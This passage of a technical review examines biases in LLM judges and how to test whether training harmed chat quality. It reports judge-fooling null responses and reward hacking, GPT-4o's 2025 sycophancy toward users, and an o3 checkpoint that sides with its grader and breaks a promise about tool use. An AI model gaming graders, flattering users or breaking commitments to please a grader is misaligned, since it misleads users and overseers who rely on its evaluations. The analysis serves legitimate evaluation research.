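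Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many earlier studies overstated self-preference. A judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and if it guesses, it will often pick its own. They therefore compared the judge's votes for its own inferior responses with its votes for other models' inferior responses to the same questions. This control removed about 90% of the self-preference they had measured.

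On AlpacaEval, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior responses a 39% chance of being better, but this was only 7 percentage points higher than the chance it gave other models' inferior responses. The gap was about zero or negative for Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, 12 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and 23 points for Gemma 2 9B. Three other language models decided which responses were inferior, so these labels may contain errors too. Pombal's ratios already include a comparison with other models' failures, and GPT-5's ratios stayed high at most levels of difficulty, so the bias is probably real for some strong judges.

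Judges can favour their own model family without being told who wrote a response. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this bias in judges from all four model families it tested, and linked much of the effect to how probable the text was under the judge model. Labels can add a separate bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. AlpacaEval avoids this label bias by hiding the models' names.

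A judge's bias towards its own model family matters less when a developer compares a policy with the model it was trained from, because both get roughly the same bonus. The bias distorts the comparison if training makes the policy write more like the judge, which can happen when the judge or a related model supplied the training data or the reward.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate student model on each set of answers. All three judges then compared the students' responses on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

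The preference leakage score measures how much better students do when their own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The same is true of Gemini's student, so the leakage score for the pair is 20%. A score of zero usually means the two judges gave the same win rates.

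| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The score compares two judges only with each other, so any preference they share cancels out. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could therefore be biased in the same way and still get the low scores in the last row.

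The bias was smaller when the judge was a model related to the teacher instead of the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

When the teachers only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the average score fell to 5.2%. This suggests that copying a judge's text causes much more leakage than learning from its choices, which is closer to how a reward model influences a policy. But a long reinforcement learning run applies far more optimisation pressure than this experiment did.

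Much of the leakage came through style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' responses, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote a response was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting, without this rewriting, lowered it to 9.8%.

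Li and colleagues also tested remedies on comparisons that people had labelled. GPT-4 erred in favour of its students' responses 17.8 percentage points more often than it erred against them. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses didn't help, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

### High scores for useless responses

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a judge can score useless responses highly. They tested "null models", which return the same text for every prompt. Their best text got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified model at the time had 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 82.6 for the best model, and 9.55 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 8.96.

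Texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which caused the judge to misidentify what it was comparing. An automated search then refined the text. The search used prompts from another dataset, so keeping the benchmark's prompts secret would not have prevented this. The raw win rate was 76.9%, and length control raised it because the text was short.

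Arena-Hard 2.0 introduced new prompts and judges, so the 2024 text may no longer work there. AlpacaEval 2's standard judge is the same GPT-4 Turbo model that Zheng and colleagues fooled. Changing the judge doesn't remove the underlying weakness, but anyone who reads a few responses will notice this trick.

Reward training can also unintentionally produce responses that fool judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies as small as Llama 3.1 8B, trained long enough with reasoning judges, learned patterns that deceived stronger judges such as GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. In Yang's experiments with rubrics, by contrast, the outside judge's scores fell as the training verifier's rose. An outside judge can therefore detect reward hacking, but a high score from one doesn't rule it out.

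### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People can share a reward's bias too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

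OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. They included offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and A/B tests in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

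The thumbs ratings and the A/B tests both depended on users' immediate reactions, so an agreeable reply could do well on both. This is the worked model with agreeableness as $s$ and people as the judges. The offline evaluations may have failed differently, by not measuring agreeableness. OpenAI didn't publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether sycophancy raised them or left them unchanged.

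OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat problems with personality, honesty or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early.

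### When a model works out what the grader wants

In the cases so far, a policy could have just learned habits that graders like. A more capable model might instead form beliefs about its grader and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

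The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were equally good, so any difference between the copies' code would show whose preference the model followed. They repeated this for other pairs, such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership, or users and the leadership.

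Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average. Results changed little for pairs that didn't include the grader, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

A second experiment gave the model a reason to be dishonest. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

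A chat benchmark is informative only if the model answers the test prompts as it would answer a user. A model that recognised AlpacaEval's public prompts could tailor its answers to an LLM judge, perhaps with more headings and more confidence, and answer ordinary users as before. In the worked model, $s$ would rise only during the test. Switching to another judge might not help if the model could predict that judge's preferences too. A developer could check for this by putting the same requests into ordinary conversations and seeing whether the answers change.

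Højmark and colleagues tested no chat benchmarks and limit their claims to the coding and honesty tasks they used. They note that a model might reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments but not in ordinary chat. Their evidence on how this tendency grows also comes from a single training run, so an effect on chat scores is still a hypothesis.

### Finding a more independent check

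The easiest check is to score the same responses with a judge from another model family. Baldo and colleagues did this for their counselling policies and found the same decline. The advantage that Raychev and colleagues had measured for Answer-Only training was much smaller with a second judge. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which improved an agent's prompt without changing its weights, measured a gain of 0.069 with the original judges and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company. If the gain had come entirely from the original judges' biases, it should have shrunk with the new judge.

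Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The items had fixed correct labels, so the correlation could be different for chat responses.

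A different type of judge may not solve this either, since decision models and LLMs made correlated errors when judging with rubrics (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than mixing families.

Human ratings can show whether an LLM judge measures something people recognise. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), LLM judges supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so the three authors rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The evaluation judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). It rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did, so they trusted its scores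 more for tracking changes during training than for measuring absolute levels of harm.

But reward models learn from human choices, and the GPT-4o trial shows that people can like the feature that training exaggerated. Raters are more useful if they have time to check claims, or if they answer a different question from the one the reward is based on. Changing the question can also help with LLM judges, as in the medical experiment, where judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

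Judgments of checkable facts, such as calculations and sourced claims, depend least on taste. LLM judges can miss the same false claims, so *JuryProbe* (2026) checks their verdicts against evidence when the risk of shared error is high.

Factual benchmarks measure only part of what makes a reply good. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions barely changed, from 55.6% to 54.9%. The model had often resisted the planted answers before training, so it may not have become much more sycophantic. Even if it had, ordinary MMLU questions might not have shown it, because they don't include a user's wrong answer for the model to agree with. To test for sycophancy, researchers have to ask each question both with and without the user's wrong suggestion and count how often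 the answer changes.

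## What an unchanged benchmark score can show

An unchanged benchmark score is informative only if the damage training might have done would have lowered it. The unchanged MMLU score in Sahoo's experiment therefore provided little evidence about sycophancy.

### When no change is evidence

Over-optimisation and forgetting would both lower chat scores. Forgetting can be substantial. When *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained models on chat without a KL penalty, the models forgot a substantial amount of mathematics. If a benchmark could detect a fall of the expected size but shows none, each is less likely to have occurred in that run.

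The strength of the evidence from an unchanged score depends on the benchmark's precision and the size of the loss in question. Suppose the measured change has a standard error of 1.76 points, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it. A measured change of zero would then be about 56 times as probable if training had caused no loss as if it had lowered the true score by 5 points. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 98% confident that there was no loss. For a loss of 2 points, the ratio is only 1.9, so someone starting from equal odds should be only 66% confident that there was no loss.

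An unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence that optimisation did no harm if there was no reason to expect the score to fall. A policy that has barely moved from its starting model will get about the same score however bad the reward is. A flat score is therefore stronger evidence when the reward rose a lot, the KL divergence from the starting model is large and training ran for a long time. Developers should report all three next to the benchmark result.

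Even then, the result supports only the conclusion that the reward rose without a large measured drop in chat quality. It doesn't show that chat quality improved.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two models are equally good, and data from a small or noisy benchmark rarely do. If a policy's win rate falls by 10 points on a benchmark with 50 prompts, the standard error is about 7 points and the difference isn't significant (p = 0.16). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 4, so a paper could truthfully report "no significant difference" even after a serious loss.

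A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it out, the null hypothesis is that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the data have to contradict that. The researcher first chooses a margin $M$, the largest loss that would still count as unimportant. If $d$ is the observed change and SE its standard error, the new model passes at the usual 5% level when

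$$d - 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} > -M$$

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% lower bound, the worst change still reasonably compatible with the data. In the 50-prompt example it is about −22 points, so the policy fails the test at any sensible margin.

Two scores can also differ significantly and still pass an equivalence test, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, treats scores in the two languages as equivalent if they differ by less than 10 points. All 12 models in that analysis passed, although four had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

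The conclusion depends on the margin, so researchers need to fix and justify it before they see the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models lose accuracy, using a margin of 3 points. That is less than the smallest improvement it found when moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion one, which was 5.2 points. A chat developer could similarly set the margin well below the gap between two model versions that users can tell apart. By contrast, *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, adopted a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, and rightly labels that analysis exploratory.

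### How much 805 prompts can show

When two models answer the same prompts, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores should be calculated from the score differences on each prompt. It is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired method because models tend to score low on the same questions, and subtracting the scores removes much of that shared variation.

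For AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, assume a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is 0. If every verdict were a clear win or loss, this would mean that about a quarter of the prompts changed verdict after training. The standard error is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{805}} = 0.0176$$

or 1.76 percentage points. If the observed change is exactly zero, the lower bound is −2.9 points. The policy passes with a margin of 3 and fails with a margin of 2.

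This example assumes a convenient result, because even if training truly changed nothing, the observed change would usually be a little above or below zero, and about half the time it would be low enough to fail. The last two columns below give the probability that a truly unchanged policy passes.

| Prompts | Standard error | Lower bound if observed change is zero | Passes with margin of 2 | Passes with margin of 3 |
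|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.24 | −3.7 | 23% | 38% |
| 805 | 1.76 | −2.9 | 31% | 52% |
| 1,700 | 1.21 | −2.0 | 50% | 80% |
| 3,900 | 0.80 | −1.3 | 80% | 98% |

Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%, meaning at least an 80% chance of passing if nothing has changed. The number of prompts this takes is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.5^2}{M^2}$$

where 0.842 corresponds to the 80%. A margin of 2 points requires about 3,900 prompts, almost five times as many as AlpacaEval has. Halving the margin to 1 point would raise the number to about 15,500.

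The assumed spread of 0.5 is realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the per-question difference between a model with score $p$ and another model is about $p(1-p)$. This gives a standard deviation of 0.5 at a score of 50% and 0.4 at 80%. Those tests mostly mark answers right or wrong, whereas AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities, which vary less than zeros and ones, so 0.5 may be slightly too high. The length-controlled win rate also comes from a fitted regression (Dubois et al.), so estimating its standard error requires repeatedly resampling the prompts and refitting.

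Averaging several answers to each prompt also makes a score more precise, because part of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt. Wang found that this part is usually larger than the part due to the choice of questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the model's randomness. Nobody has shown that chat prompts have the same ratio, but if it were exactly one half on AlpacaEval, averaging four answers per prompt from each model would cut the spread from 0.5 to 0.32 and raise the lower bound from −2.9 to −1.8.

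Developers can also average results over neighbouring checkpoints. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs from the same starting model differed by 1.7 standard errors on a 500-task coding test, which is only weak evidence that one was better. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Related prompts, by contrast, increase the standard error. Miller shows that when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the true standard error can be three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. The original Arena-Hard drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, so its 500 prompts may give only as much information as a somewhat smaller number of independent prompts. With pairs, the standard error can grow by at most 41%.

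### Variation between training runs

The calculation so far treats the trained policy as fixed. That is right for a claim about one finished model, such as one a developer is about to release. A claim that a training method preserves chat quality is broader, because another run of the same method could produce a model with different chat quality.

Differences between training runs can be larger than the error from a limited number of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some initial weights. The scores were 76.2, 76.4 and 68.7, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had already built five more training datasets to fix differences smaller than the gap between these runs. They calculate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point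 effect would take about 40 runs of each recipe.

That figure comes from supervised fine-tuning and a reasoning test, so it may not apply to chat models trained by reinforcement learning. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a small language model, most standard deviations across three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, though one reached 6.9.

Suppose the standard deviation between chat training runs is 2 points. For a single run on 805 prompts, the combined standard error is

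$$\sqrt{1.76^2 + 2^2} = 2.66$$

and an observed change of zero has a lower bound of −4.4. Averaging three runs would raise the bound to about −3.5, still too low for a margin of 3. In practice it would be lower still, because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. A single flat result on AlpacaEval is thus weak evidence that a method is safe to use again.

### How a flat score can mislead

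More prompts and more runs reduce random error, but a precise measurement can still hide a loss.

A benchmark may be close to saturated, meaning that the model already wins nearly every comparison. The win rate then changes little whether the model gets better or worse. A drop of 0.5 in the policy's Bradley–Terry score lowers a 50% win rate by 12 points but a 95% win rate by only 3, so a 3-point margin allows a much larger decline near the top of the scale. AlpacaEval has this problem even for small models, since the 4-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues trained reached 80.9%. Having the judge compare the trained policy directly with its starting model avoids the problem. A win rate of 50% then means no change, and a drop of 0.5 lowers it by 12 points however strong both models are.

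A benchmark score can stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. If training raises the win rate by 3 points on 600 prompts and lowers it by 9 on the other 205, the average hardly moves. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) counts improvements and regressions separately before subtracting them, so these changes are visible. The net change is zero whether ten prompts improve and ten get worse or a hundred improve and a hundred get worse, but the policy has changed far more in the second case.

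In a preliminary test covering seven aspects of alignment, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on harmful advice left the overall score unchanged but clearly shifted two of the seven. One was the tendency to seek more resources than a task needs. Kaplan then measured those two again with new questions, so the finding didn't depend on picking the largest changes from the first test. Chat researchers can likewise choose prompt categories in advance and report each one. Each category needs enough prompts of its own, because even with 205 prompts an ordinary significance test would miss a true 9-point loss about a quarter of the time.

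Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single answer, if a style that the judge rates highly makes up for lost accuracy. Separate scores by category wouldn't reveal this.

Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint can also hide a loss. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints, all of them truly 2 points worse than the starting model, and reports the best score. If the errors were independent, with a standard error of 1.76, that score would be about 2.7 points too high on average, and the loss would look like a gain of 0.7. Real checkpoints share prompts and much of their behaviour, so the bias would be smaller. Qi and colleagues picked their checkpoint using AlpacaEval itself, but their gain was far too large for this bias to explain. When the reported change is near zero, however, a bias of a point or two can make a loss look like no change. Developers can avoid the bias by choosing the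 checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another. Splitting AlpacaEval in half would lower the bound for an observed change of zero from −2.9 to −4.1, so using a second benchmark is better.

An unchanged score may also mean that quality rose earlier in training and is now falling. On the example curve for Gao's experiments, quality is back at its starting level at a KL divergence of 148 and still falling, so a developer who tested only that checkpoint might decide that further training was safe. Besides testing earlier checkpoints, developers can train a little past the intended stopping point to see whether the score drops.

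Finally, the result can depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can run with reasoning on or off, on medical advice that was partly harmful. Until the harmful share reached 90%, the model's answers with reasoning on looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share grew. Kaplan measured alignment, not chat quality, but a chat model with such a switch needs testing in both modes.

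### Testing a published claim

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that training for factual accuracy came "without performance degradation on instruction following, math, or code". The paper describes training Qwen3-8B with a binary (all-or-nothing) reward and, separately, with a VeriScore reward, which gives partial credit for the share of claims that the evidence supports.

The table gives the results on chat and instruction following. The lower bounds are estimates from Wang's rule, since the study's results tables don't include standard errors. These estimates don't account for variation between training runs.

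| Test | Before | Binary reward | Change | Estimated lower bound | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 54.7 | 53.9 | −0.8 | −3.7 | 42.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 59.4 | 59.3 | −0.1 | −2.9 | – |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 18.7 | 17.9 | −0.8 | −3.7 | 14.9 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −4.5 | 88.7 |

With a margin of 3 points, only the raw AlpacaEval score passes, and it does so narrowly. The main AlpacaEval result is about twice as likely if training had no effect as if it lowered the score by 3 points, which is weak evidence against a 3-point drop.

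The evidence against a large loss is much stronger. Training with the binary reward changed the model a lot. Its rate of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and its biographies shrank from 30 claims to 13.6 while keeping almost as many correct ones. The VeriScore run, which reduced false claims by a similar amount, lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, about seven standard errors. So a factual reward can greatly lower this model's chat score, and the benchmark can detect such a drop, but the binary reward did not cause one.

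The study stopped training if a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any of its ten general-ability benchmarks. The final scores come from those same benchmarks, so the rule may have limited the losses reported. If 10% means a tenth of the starting score, the rule allowed a loss of about 5.5 points on AlpacaEval. It probably had little effect on the binary run, because training typically lasted 2,000 steps, whereas the VeriScore run had to stop at 1,000. The strength of the KL penalty mattered more. With a weaker penalty, the binary reward also led to short, uninformative answers and a lower win rate. The claim therefore applies only to the binary reward with a suitable penalty.

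The average over all ten benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 62.2, which the study presents as matching the original model. But this is a mild case of gains and losses cancelling out, because the average combines a 4-point gain on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, with small losses on all three tests of chat and instruction following.

The 4-billion-parameter version's result is somewhat reassuring, because its length-controlled win rate rose from 41.7% to 43.0%. The average change over the two models is +0.25 points. If their errors were independent, the lower bound would be about −1.8 points, which would pass with a margin of 2. But the two models answered the same prompts, so their errors may not be independent, and pooling them after seeing the results is exploratory in the same way as *PRISM*'s margin.

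Per-prompt scores would allow a proper test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that turns a table of such scores into a confidence interval for the difference between two models. Supporting the broader claim about the method would also require repeat training runs.

### Are these just failures to find an effect?

A result of "no significant difference" shows only that researchers failed to find a loss, and testing on fewer prompts makes that result more likely. In a non-inferiority test, fewer prompts make the lower bound worse and the policy more likely to fail. A researcher who uses this test to claim that nothing was lost therefore has to collect enough data to rule out a loss.

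But the objection still applies to a benchmark that doesn't measure quality. If a judge chose winners at random, every model would have a win rate near 50%. Given enough prompts, the difference between any two models would be close to zero with a narrow interval, so a policy ruined by training would appear unchanged. Medical researchers have the same worry about trials that compare two drugs without a placebo, because two useless drugs also look equivalent.

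Kaplan addresses this by calibrating the test. One check compares two samples of answers from the same model, and the difference should be close to zero. In another, the researcher deliberately causes a change with a known dose and confirms that the test detects it. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data from none to all and found that the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

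Without training anything, a chat developer could check whether a benchmark detects a small loss in quality. If a weaker model's win rate is 30 points lower than the policy's, replacing a random tenth of the policy's answers with the weaker model's should lower the score by about 3 points. If the benchmark doesn't show that drop, an unchanged score can't support a claim that the policy lost no more than 3 points. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the VeriScore run accidentally provided a similar test, but with a drop of 12.5 points. It shows that AlpacaEval can detect a large loss in this model, but not whether it would have detected a small one.
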